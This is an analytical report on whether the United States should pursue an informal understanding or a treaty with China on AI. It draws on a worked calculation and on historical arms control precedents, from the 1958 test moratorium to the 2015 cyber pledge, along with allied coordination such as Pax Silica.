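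### How a divided Senate changes the choice

The political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy in 1988 as bargaining at two tables, one with the foreign government and one at home. A deal is possible only if it is politically acceptable in both countries. In the United States, the form of an agreement affects which deals are possible. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and since the 1960s neither party has held the 67 seats needed to approve one on its own. An informal agreement needs no Senate vote, so the president can accept deals that those 34 senators would reject.

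Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee in 2015 that the Obama administration had not made the Iran nuclear deal a treaty because getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible", Bradley and colleagues report. He was exaggerating, since the Senate approved the entry of Finland and Sweden into NATO by a wide margin in 2022. But that treaty strengthened an alliance, whereas senators would have to trust China to approve an AI treaty.

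An informal agreement avoids the Senate but still depends on domestic politics. The Obama administration could carry out its promises to Iran only because Congress had already given the president the power to waive sanctions. Similarly, a president could carry out an informal bargain on chip exports, which the government already regulates, more easily than a cap on training models. Washington also loses some leverage by keeping an agreement informal. A negotiator who needs 67 Senate votes can plausibly tell Beijing that a concession would sink the treaty, but that claim is harder to believe when the president can agree alone.

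Some voters may also want a treaty for its own sake. *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008) discusses the idea that governments supply "real" treaties because domestic groups demand them. Raustiala sees some support for this idea, because non-binding agreements seem most common in technical fields where such groups are weak, but he doubts that the groups are as naive about international law as the argument requires. AI is no longer a purely technical subject in American politics. If the public demanded lasting protection, a statement by two presidents might not be enough.

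### When a binding promise is worth more

The legal scholar Guzman asks why governments often make their promises less credible by choosing non-binding texts and leaving out monitoring and dispute settlement, when international law already offers few ways to enforce a promise. He argues that binding terms, monitoring and dispute settlement make compliance more likely, but also make a breach more damaging to the offender's reputation, and the partner does not gain what the offender loses. Governments may therefore prefer a weaker promise if they think a breach is fairly likely. AI officials who cannot predict what their own companies will build in three years are in that position.

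A binding form is more useful when one country has to give something up before the other does. Bradley and colleagues observe that non-binding agreements work well where each country can simply stop cooperating if the other does. A government that gets no warnings through an incident channel, for example, can stop sending them. But under a limit on development, a company that postpones a large training run loses months that it cannot recover if its rival breaks the deal. The government making that sacrifice has good reason to want a promise that will outlast the leader who made it. For the 2003 agreement on reducing nuclear weapons, Bush first proposed a non-binding text, but Vladimir Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to secure the American commitment.

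A treaty would probably reassure Beijing more than Washington. It would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and therefore support from both parties, so Chinese officials could learn something from its passage about what the next president might do. American officials would learn little from ratification in China, because the Communist Party controls the process. The treaty would still reassure Beijing only partly, because a later president could withdraw.

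An American competition official described a sequence like the one in the forecast to Bradley and colleagues. He called non-binding agreements "trust-building exercises" and said his office tends to use them with China, India and Russia. Once trust exists, he said, a binding agreement might follow. This is one office's view, and the study lists binding US competition agreements with partners such as Canada, Germany and Japan, but none with China.

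### A worked comparison

A small calculation can show when starting informally is worthwhile. All its numbers are invented, including the 20-year period for counting benefits.

| Invented input | Direct attempt at a treaty | Informal start |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the informal deal begins | No informal deal | 1 year |
| Delay before a treaty can take effect | 5 years | 7 years |
| Chance that the treaty is ratified | 30% | To be calculated |
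| Yearly value of the treaty | 10 points | 10 points |
| Yearly value of the informal deal | None | 3 points |
| Yearly chance that the informal deal lapses | Does not apply | 20% |

The calculation also assumes that the two governments are certain to reach the informal deal, that a ratified treaty replaces it and never lapses, and that a point in year 20 is worth as much as a point today. It counts a failed attempt to go straight to a treaty as worth nothing.

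A treaty reached directly would operate for 15 of the 20 years and produce 150 points. With a 30 percent chance of ratification, the direct attempt is worth 45 points on average.

The informal deal is certain to operate in its first year, and the chance that it is still operating falls by a fifth each year, to 80 percent in the second year and 64 percent in the third. Over 19 years it operates for an average of 4.9 years and produces 14.8 points. A later treaty would operate for 13 years and produce 130 points, but the informal deal would have produced an average of 3.7 points in those years anyway, so ratification adds 126.3 points. The informal start needs another 30.2 points to match the direct attempt, which requires a 24 percent chance of later ratification (30.2 divided by 126.3).

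An informal start is a better choice than a direct attempt at a treaty if it lowers the chance of ratification from 30 percent by less than 6 percentage points. The break-even point is therefore a 24 percent chance of a later treaty, but changing just one of the invented inputs moves it a long way.

| Change to the inputs | Chance of ratification by the direct route | Break-even chance after an informal start |
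|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 24% |
| A direct treaty is unlikely | 10% | Almost 0% |
| A direct treaty is likely | 60% | Almost 60% |
| The informal deal is worth 1 point a year | 30% | 31% |
| The informal deal has a 50% yearly chance of lapsing | 30% | 30% |

Whether an informal start makes sense depends most on the Senate's likely attitude to a treaty. If a treaty has only a 10 percent chance, an informal deal is worthwhile even if it removes almost all of that chance. If a treaty is likely, an informal deal is worthwhile only if it barely lowers the treaty's chance. An informal deal worth 1 point a year would have to raise that chance slightly just to make up for the two-year delay, so a vague statement of principle is a poor substitute for a treaty that governments could get. An informal deal might raise the chance of a treaty by giving officials practice in checking each other's promises,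 or lower it by relieving the pressure to do more.

A president may count benefits over a shorter period than 20 years. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a treaty that took five years would bring him no benefit in office, even if it were certain to pass. He could announce an informal deal within months, which gives him a reason to start with one even where the 20-year calculation favours going straight for a treaty.

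## How often did informal understandings lead to treaties in past arms control?

In the worked comparison above, an informal start was the better choice if it left at least a 24 percent chance of a later treaty. The eleven past arms control cases in the table provide a rough check on that figure. In eight of them, the United States began with a promise that was not clearly legally binding. In two it sought a treaty from the outset, and in one it signed a treaty and kept to its limits without ever ratifying it.

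The cases are hand-picked. Most are well-documented attempts by the United States and a rival to limit a dangerous weapon. The climate and cyber cases are included as the closest recent examples of deals between an American and a Chinese president. The list includes failures because a list of only famous treaties would make every informal step look successful. McDonnell (2023) took a similar precaution in *Working with the Adversary* by studying one success, one failure and one early success that later collapsed.

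The years between run from the first promise to the day the treaty opened for signature.

| First instrument | Form | Date | Later treaty | Years between | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | Parallel public statements | 31 October 1958 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 4.8 | Each country's own instruments, before and after the treaty |
| Pledge against nuclear weapons in orbit | Statements of intention and a UN resolution | 17 October 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 3.3 | Each country's own intelligence |
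| Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons | Unilateral statement | 25 November 1969 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 2.4 | No inspections, before or after |
| US-Soviet chemical weapons memorandum | Signed memorandum | 23 September 1989 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 3.3 | Data exchange and trial inspections, then international inspectors |
| US-China climate announcement | Joint announcement | 12 November 2014 | Paris Agreement, open for signature in 2016 | 1.4 | None at first, then national reports with expert review |
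| Presidential nuclear initiatives | Reciprocal unilateral statements | 27 September 1991 | None | – | None |
| US-China non-targeting pledge | Announcement by two presidents | 27 June 1998 | None | – | None |
| Obama-Xi cyber understanding | Matching statements | 25 September 2015 | None | – | Private security firms and US intelligence |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Treaty from the outset | 6 February 1922 | – | – | No inspections, but large ships are easy to count |
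| Baruch Plan | Proposed treaty | 14 June 1946 | None | – | An international authority with inspectors |
| SALT II | Signed treaty, never ratified | 18 June 1979 | Observed informally until 1986 | – | Satellites and other national means |

Two of the eight informal entries are open to dispute. US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the 1989 memorandum, which set out detailed duties, so a lawyer might class it as a binding executive agreement. Nixon acted alone in 1969, so his statement was not an understanding with anyone.

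### How the test moratorium began

In the 1950s the nuclear powers tested their bombs in the open air, and radioactive fallout spread far beyond the test sites. In March 1954 an American bomb tested at Bikini atoll exploded with almost twice the expected force and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, according to the State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, an official history published with the treaty's text. In 1955 the Soviet Union proposed ending tests as part of a wider disarmament plan, but for three years the Western powers refused to stop testing without progress on other weapons.

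On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did too. McDonnell points out that the timing suited the Soviets, who had just finished one series of tests when the Americans were about to begin another. President Dwight Eisenhower was angry, but his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, advised him that insisting on the freedom to test made the United States look militaristic. Eisenhower went ahead with the planned series and added more tests to it, in case he decided on a pause afterwards.

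Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer to work out whether secret tests could be detected. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop U.S. testing for one year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). The United States would then renew the pause a year at a time if an inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making progress.

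The State Department describes the moratorium as a set of public statements "in varying degrees of specificity and with various caveats". The three governments never signed a text. The United States stopped testing when the talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union, which had held 17 tests in September and October, held two more on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that these tests relieved the United States of any obligation, but that it would hold off testing "for the time being". Because there was no treaty, he could overlook the breach without setting a legal precedent, and the moratorium continued past its first week.

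### How well the moratorium held

None of the three governments held a full-scale test for almost three years, but American scientists carried out very small experiments at Los Alamos during that time. *Hydronuclear experiments*, a report from the laboratory, says that some of them released a slight amount of nuclear energy, which it calls insignificant, and that the experiments exposed safety problems in existing weapons. McDonnell thinks extremely low-yield tests violated at least the spirit of the moratorium. Nobody could settle whether they did, because there was no agreed definition of a test.

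France had not promised to refrain from nuclear testing, and it exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet government warned in May 1961 that further French tests might force it to resume its own.

In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower let the American commitment to suspend nuclear testing lapse at the end of that year and promised only to announce any new tests in advance. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, promised not to resume testing unless the West did. For the last 20 months of the moratorium, the United States refrained from tests it had declared itself free to hold.

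The moratorium did not cover preparations for testing, and both governments made them. In *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, Defence Secretary Neil McElroy reported that he had ordered preparations for a limited series of tests no earlier than February 1960 and a larger one by the middle of that year. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, US intelligence later estimated that Soviet officials had been arranging the logistics of their next series since the spring of 1961, and that Soviet weapon designers had been hard at work since 1958.

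On 30 August 1961, after months of preparation, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It began two days later and held more than 40 tests in two months. The United States resumed underground testing within about two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April.

### Why the moratorium collapsed

McDonnell attributes both the success and the failure to the same three conditions. Rivals are more likely to cooperate on nuclear risks when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders think about the long term and when cheating is hard to hide. All three were favourable in the autumn of 1958 but had worsened by 1961.

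In January 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that new test data had raised the estimate of the smallest underground explosion that could be reliably detected from about five kilotons to about 20. This made cheating on a test ban look easier, so the United States would need many more monitoring posts or would have to leave smaller explosions out of the treaty. Burr and Montford say that the new estimate, which had made the American demands harder to meet, turned out to be wrong.

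In February 1959 a senior State Department official, Douglas Dillon, told colleagues that Washington no longer expected Moscow to accept adequate inspection and now aimed to avoid blame when the test ban talks failed. The negotiators still came close in the spring of 1960, when they agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests and place a moratorium on those. They had yet to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. Leaders might have settled both at their summit in Paris, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

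The balance of advantage changed last, when a dangerous dispute over West Berlin in 1961 made new weapons seem more valuable to both governments. Military leaders in both countries were also pressing for tests.

### From a broad promise to a narrow treaty

Kennedy, who succeeded Eisenhower in January 1961, concluded that the informal method had failed. In a broadcast published as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), he promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for tests that might never take place. In his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), he again ruled out an indefinite moratorium, though he postponed some tests while talks continued.

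Negotiators still had to decide how a treaty would handle underground tests. The United States first asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later came down to seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet government never offered more than three, and in July 1963 Khrushchev refused even one. He later wrote that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

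The governments solved the problem of detecting underground tests by leaving them out of the treaty. According to a Hoover Institution account, instruments of the time could miss a small explosion in a large cavern. Tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space were much easier to detect from a distance. The Western governments had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in 1959 and again in 1961, and Moscow had rejected it both times. When Khrushchev accepted a ban in all three environments in July 1963, negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. The U.S. Senate approved it 80 to 19.

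*Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) credits the change to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and to public fear of fallout. It also reports that Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The State Department credits the years of talks with narrowing the disagreements. Those talks were part of the 1958 bargain, so the moratorium probably helped. But it had collapsed 23 months before the treaty was ready to sign, and the nuclear powers held a record 178 tests in 1962.

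The 1963 treaty was narrower than the informal moratorium, which had covered tests everywhere. It banned the tests that each government could detect with its own instruments but not underground tests, which would have required inspectors to verify and which continued for another three decades. Kimball and Boese think the treaty reduced public pressure for a full ban by removing the fallout. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature only in 1996 and is still not in force.

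China also limited what the treaty could do. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy and his advisers hoped an agreement with Moscow would isolate China and discourage its nuclear programme. China refused to join and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

### Promises that became treaties sooner

In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific and damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*. Kennedy's advisers unanimously opposed a ban on weapons in space because inspectors might expose secret American spy satellites and the United States could not find a bomb once it was in orbit. Kennedy overruled them and asked whether the country had to insist on inspection in every field. After an American official privately told a Soviet diplomat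 in September 1963 that Washington would not insist on inspection, the Soviet foreign minister quickly and publicly proposed a joint declaration.

US officials wanted the 1963 US-Soviet understanding against putting nuclear weapons in orbit to stay informal. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* records Secretary of State Dean Rusk saying that "we were not thinking of a treaty or formal agreement". He had also told his Soviet counterpart that the draft declaration looked too formal. Nine days later the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution welcoming the two governments' stated intention, and governments later used its wording in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty.

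This is the clearest case of an informal promise becoming binding law with its content intact. The promise was easy to make, since neither government gave up a weapon it had deployed. Making it binding did not solve the problem of verification. Porteous notes that the treaty provides for inspections on the Moon but not in Earth orbit. In 2024 the White House accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied.

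The Biological Weapons Convention took even less time. Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969. By then Britain had already submitted a draft treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons had much military use. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 with no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to build a huge secret weapons programme.

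The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses this history in *AI Dialogue with China* to argue that the United States should talk to Beijing but sign nothing. In its view, formal limits that nobody can verify restrain only the countries that obey them. This history supports the worry about verification better than the objection to treaties. The United States had already given up its weapons by an informal, one-sided decision, so the treaty did not create the American disadvantage. The Soviet Union could have deceived the United States just as easily without a treaty.

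The United States and the Soviet Union practiced verification informally before the treaty banning chemical weapons. Under a 1989 memorandum, they exchanged data on their stockpiles and arranged trial visits to each other's sites. By then, diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating a global ban for about a decade. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, but the U.S. Senate did not approve it until April 1997.

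The US-China climate announcement of November 2014 came closest to the sequence in the forecast. Obama and Xi each announced a national target, and 13 months later they and about 190 other governments agreed on a binding text, the Paris Agreement. But the targets stayed voluntary, including the two announced in Beijing. Obama also joined the agreement without a Senate vote, so it is not a treaty in the American sense.

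### The 2015 cyber understanding

American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing trade secrets and passing them to Chinese companies. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers, and in 2015 Obama created a power to impose sanctions on hackers. Just before Xi's state visit that September, US officials signaled that they might use it.

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither of their governments would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security, which both governments practise. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the two governments also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help in cybercrime investigations and to set up two high-level working groups and a hotline.

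The announcement included no means of verification, so the best public evidence came from FireEye, an American security company that investigates break-ins for its customers. FireEye counted 262 successful attacks by 72 suspected Chinese groups between early 2013 and June 2016, 182 of them on US companies, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Monthly break-ins fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

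Much of that fall came before the announcement. According to FireEye's account in The Cipher Brief, Chinese operations fell from more than 60 in 2013 to just over 30 by early 2015, around two dozen shortly before the deal and a handful afterwards. If a handful means five, about two-thirds of the decline had already happened when Obama and Xi spoke. *Chinese cyberespionage is down. That's a win for Obama's diplomacy*, an opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor, says the decline began after the 2014 charges, with a further sharp drop in July 2015, when sanctions had become a real threat. On this evidence, American pressure had helped to start the decline, and the understanding recorded and probably reinforced it.

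Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that the hackers might have become harder to detect. A US official told Fortune (2016) that the government was not yet ready to say China was fully complying, and FireEye had found at least two American companies hacked that year. Scott Warren Harold of RAND, a research organisation, told The Cipher Brief that many observers suspected a temporary change of tactics. Former officials suggested to MIT Technology Review that stealing purely commercial secrets had never been a priority for the central government, which would mean Xi had given up little.

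The improvement did not last. The two governments repeated the pledge in October 2017, but in December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general said the conduct broke China's 2015 promise. By then the two countries were in a trade war.

### Why the cyber understanding stayed informal

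The United States and China had no treaty talks that could have built on the understanding, and neither asked for any. A treaty would also have been very hard to write. The same break-in can serve a defence ministry or a private company, so whether it violates the promise depends on who later uses the stolen files. Both governments would have had to reveal a good deal about their own spying to argue about a violation.

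A treaty would have added little to American enforcement either, because the pressure on China came from criminal charges and sanctions, which the president could use without one. The two governments also had not agreed on the principle. China never admitted to the earlier thefts, and an article in The Cipher Brief argues that the American distinction between state and private targets is alien to Chinese leaders because the state controls the most important parts of their economy.

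Other governments adopted the promise without making it more binding. Xi made a similar commitment to Britain in October 2015, and G20 leaders endorsed the same principle that November.

A more hopeful commentary in Lawfare argues that private companies can encourage a government to keep an informal promise by publishing proof that it is doing so. FireEye could publish such proof because break-ins leave traces on the victims' networks, but a company's training of its own AI models would leave far fewer traces for outsiders to find.

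### Two other promises that never became treaties

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and from ships. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar steps eight days later. A coup had almost removed Gorbachev in August, and Bush mainly wanted to act quickly, while somebody in Moscow still controlled the weapons. Once the two countries had pulled back thousands of warheads, the Americans had less reason to negotiate a treaty. They later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised, but the two countries had not agreed on inspections or any other way to check.

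In 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin pledged that their countries would no longer aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other. The pledge required little of either country, since crews can retarget a modern missile in minutes. Outsiders can't see where a missile is aimed, so a treaty would have made the promise more formal but no easier to check.

### When governments started with a treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty shows that rivals can agree to binding limits without an informal understanding first. In November 1921 the US secretary of state opened a conference by proposing that the main naval powers scrap specific ships, and 12 weeks later five countries signed the treaty. Battleships take years to build and are impossible to hide, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The R Street Institute argues that AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage. Chips come closest, but counting them reveals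 less than counting battleships did.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, a departure the treaty's critics stress. But the text required two years' warning, so the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936. The two days' notice that Moscow gave in 1961 helped no one. A binding text can give other countries time even when it cannot stop one from leaving.

The Baruch Plan failed completely. In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, using inspectors as well as punishments that no government could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only once this system was working, but the Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the American weapons destroyed first. The plan would have required the most intrusive inspections of any case in the table, at a time when the two governments had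 no experience of checking each other.

With SALT II, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, the treaty came before the informal understanding. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never voted. Each government still said it would respect the main limits as long as the other did, and the United States did not exceed them until November 1986. This informal arrangement lasted more than seven years, much longer than the test moratorium. It had the advantage of a finished treaty text, with agreed definitions and counting rules, and each country could watch the other's missile silos by satellite.

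### The shares and the intervals

A binding agreement followed five of the eight informal first steps, or 63 percent. The figure changes with the definition.

| What counts | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any later binding agreement | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Only a treaty that the Senate approved | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Leaving out Nixon's one-sided statement | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Leaving out the doubtful 1989 memorandum | 4 of 7 | 57% |
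| Weapons only, without climate and cyber | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Only if the treaty made the whole informal promise binding | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Only informal steps between the United States and China | 1 of 3 | 33% |

The next-to-last row excludes the test ban, which did not cover underground tests, and the Paris Agreement, which left national targets voluntary. The only success in the last row is the Paris Agreement, which involved nearly 200 governments and never went to the US Senate. None of the three US-China understandings led to a bilateral treaty.

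When a binding agreement followed an informal promise, it opened for signature an average of 3.0 years later, with a range of 1.4 to 4.8 years. Governments then had to ratify it. Agreements took effect an average of 4.8 years after the first informal promise, ranging from 2.0 years for the Paris Agreement to 7.6 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The seven years in the worked comparison are therefore close to the slow end of that range.

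The three informal steps that have not led to a treaty are 11, 28 and 35 years old. A treaty could still follow any of them, but all three are already well past the longest gap between an informal step and its treaty.

### How far to trust these figures

Eight cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If they were a random sample from a large number of similar understandings, five successes out of eight would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 91 percent. Reclassifying one case would change the share by 12.5 percentage points.

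These cases are not a random sample, and they probably make informal steps look more successful than they were. Historians write about the 1958 moratorium partly because a treaty followed, while few people remember a joint statement that led to nothing. If the list contains every success but only one in three failures, the real record is 5 out of 14, or 36 percent. If it contains only one in ten failures, the share falls to 14 percent, below the break-even point in the worked comparison. Over 220 of the joint statements that Bradley and colleagues collected were mainly about defence. Hardly any of those can have led to a treaty, although most were probably never meant to.

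The list also cannot show that treaties usually begin informally. Five of the seven signed agreements in the first table had an informal forerunner, but the table omits three major US-Soviet treaties whose negotiators sought a treaty from the start. These covered missile defences (1972), intermediate-range missiles (1987) and long-range weapons (1991). Including them lowers the share to five out of ten. Even this count depends on judgement, because leaders often agree on the outline of a treaty informally while their officials are still negotiating it. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev settled the main ceilings of SALT II this way at Vladivostok in 1974.

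The order of events also does not prove that the informal step caused the treaty. In four of the five successes, treaty negotiations were already under way or scheduled when the informal promise was made. The test ban talks opened on the day the moratorium began, the British draft on biological weapons was already before negotiators in Geneva, the chemical weapons talks were about a decade old, and governments had set 2015 as the deadline for a climate agreement. Only the 1963 pledge on weapons in orbit became a treaty without such a process. None of the three failures had treaty talks under way or scheduled.

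Informal understandings led to treaties in all four cases where a treaty was already in preparation, and in one of the four where it was not. If the three failures had been distributed among the eight cases by chance, all three would have fallen in the second group about 7 percent of the time. The pattern is suggestive, but the evidence is weak because the same eight cases were used both to find the pattern and to test it. The United States and China have announced no negotiations on an AI treaty, which puts their understandings of 2026 in the second group.

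## How could the United States and its allies settle on what to seek from China?

Most of the informal promises that led to treaties were made while negotiators were already preparing a treaty. Some of that preparation happens within alliances, whose members have to agree among themselves while one of them talks to the rival. The United States did this with its NATO allies over nuclear weapons in the 1960s and again in 1979, and with Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking machines in 2023. The allies had far more influence in 1979 than in the other two cases, mainly because Washington could not carry out its plan without them.

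### What NATO allies asked about the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under Article I of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries with nuclear weapons promise not to give the weapons, or control over them, to anyone. Under Article II, the other members promise not to accept them. At the time, the United States kept nuclear bombs in West Germany and other NATO countries, and allied pilots were to drop some of them in a war. Allied governments wanted to know whether the treaty would end that arrangement.

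American and Soviet negotiators worked out the core of Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves in late 1966. Washington then took the draft to its allies and answered their questions in writing. American officials explained that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited. It did not cover American weapons stationed on allied soil under American control, because no weapons would be transferred "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", and at that point the treaty would no longer apply. It also did not stop allies from planning together for nuclear war.

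US officials showed these interpretations to Soviet diplomats in 1967 and published them when the treaty went to the Senate in July 1968. Moscow did not challenge them at the time. That committed it less than explicit agreement would have, and Russian officials have since argued that NATO's arrangement breaks the treaty.

The allies learned what the two superpowers had drafted and then limited the harm to their own interests, but they did not choose what to seek from Moscow. The West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained in February 1967 of "atomic complicity" between Washington and Moscow, and his country did not ratify the treaty until 1975. Still, the interpretations were an informal understanding among allies about a deal with a rival, and governments reached it before anyone signed the treaty.

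Something similar could happen with the rule on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen. South Korea has a combined military command with the United States, and Japan's missile defences work closely with American ones. Both governments would need to know whether an automated defence against incoming missiles counts as a "major military action". An agreed American answer, given to the allies and shown to Beijing, would be a modest common position that officials could write in a few pages.

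### NATO's two-part decision of 1979

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. The US-Soviet talks on long-range weapons did not cover it. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, raised the problem in a speech in London in October 1977. He worried that Washington would negotiate away the threat to the United States and leave the threat to Europe in place.

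NATO gave the problem to two groups of officials, one studying new missiles and the other working out what to ask of the Soviet Union. On 12 December 1979, allied ministers adopted both groups' proposals together, in what historians call the dual-track decision. The United States would station 572 new missiles in five European countries from 1983, and meanwhile offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons on both sides. The decision was a political commitment, and each host government still had to agree to take the missiles on its territory.

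The allies also set up a Special Consultative Group, in which American officials discussed the Geneva negotiations with allied officials while they were under way. The allies did not take part in the negotiations themselves, but they heard about proposals and could object to them. This did not always work, and in July 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, sketched a compromise with his Soviet counterpart during a walk in the woods near Geneva without consulting the allies. Washington and Moscow both rejected it, and Schmidt learned of it only later.

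Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived in Europe, and came back in 1985. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was signed on 8 December 1987, almost eight years after the NATO decision. It eliminated the whole class of land-based intermediate-range missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev's change of policy probably mattered more to that result than allied unity, but without the NATO decision the United States would have had no missiles in Europe to trade away.

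This precedent fits the forecast best. The allies first agreed informally on what to seek, then Washington negotiated, and a treaty came at the end. But there was no informal deal with Moscow in between. The allies had influence because the American bargaining position depended on missile bases in their countries. The treaty's inspections also needed their permission, and three days after the treaty was signed, the United States and the five host countries signed a separate binding agreement to let Soviet inspectors in. An AI deal that called for inspections of Dutch machine factories or Korean memory plants would need similar permission.

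### The unpublished chip arrangement of 2023

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. American machine makers complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their customers. At the end of January 2023 officials from the three countries met in Washington and reached an arrangement, which the governments never published but journalists reported almost at once.

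Japan and the Netherlands then each changed their own export rules, without naming China. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list from 23 July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for more of ASML's machines on 1 September. The Dutch rules took effect almost 11 months after the American rule, and Chinese factories used the time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

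The arrangement shows that a common position can be informal, unpublished and still effective. The United States acted first, alone, and then persuaded the others. It was helped by the American parts in ASML's machines, which gave it a legal basis for extending its own rules to them. What the Dutch and Japanese governments received in return, if anything, is not public.

Allies can also agree more easily on what to deny a rival than on what to ask of it. Each government could apply its controls under its own law without waiting for Beijing's reply, and none had to decide what concession would be enough to lift them. To reach a common position on an AI deal, the governments would have to agree on what concession would be enough.

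### What the allies have signed since

The main American-led group on AI is Pax Silica, a coalition for securing the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with seven signatories, and by August 2026 it had 24, according to AI Central's newsletter *Tug-of-War*. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom joined early, but the Netherlands and the EU did not sign until late June 2026. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* described their initial absence as a further sign of the transatlantic rift under Trump. Taiwan has guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

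The new European members gave mostly commercial reasons for joining Pax Silica. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said joining would strengthen the country's trading position and economic security. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites secure supply chains and new business opportunities. Neither announcement mentions a negotiation with Beijing.

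EU governments disagreed about joining Pax Silica, a US-led chip alliance. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour, while France and several others asked whether it could limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. The Commission confirmed with the State Department that the declaration was not legally binding. If EU governments needed that reassurance for a text on supply chains, they would probably want much more before letting Washington speak for them on AI.

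Japan and South Korea also signed their own non-binding technology memoranda with Washington on 28 and 29 October 2025, just before Trump met Xi in Busan. Both cover AI exports, research, protection of sensitive technology and cooperation between national institutes that test AI models, but neither contains an agreed request to China. At a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, 35 governments signed a further text, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). In that text, which the ministry published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, they support "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research and private investment, but do not discuss loss of control or any deal with a rival.

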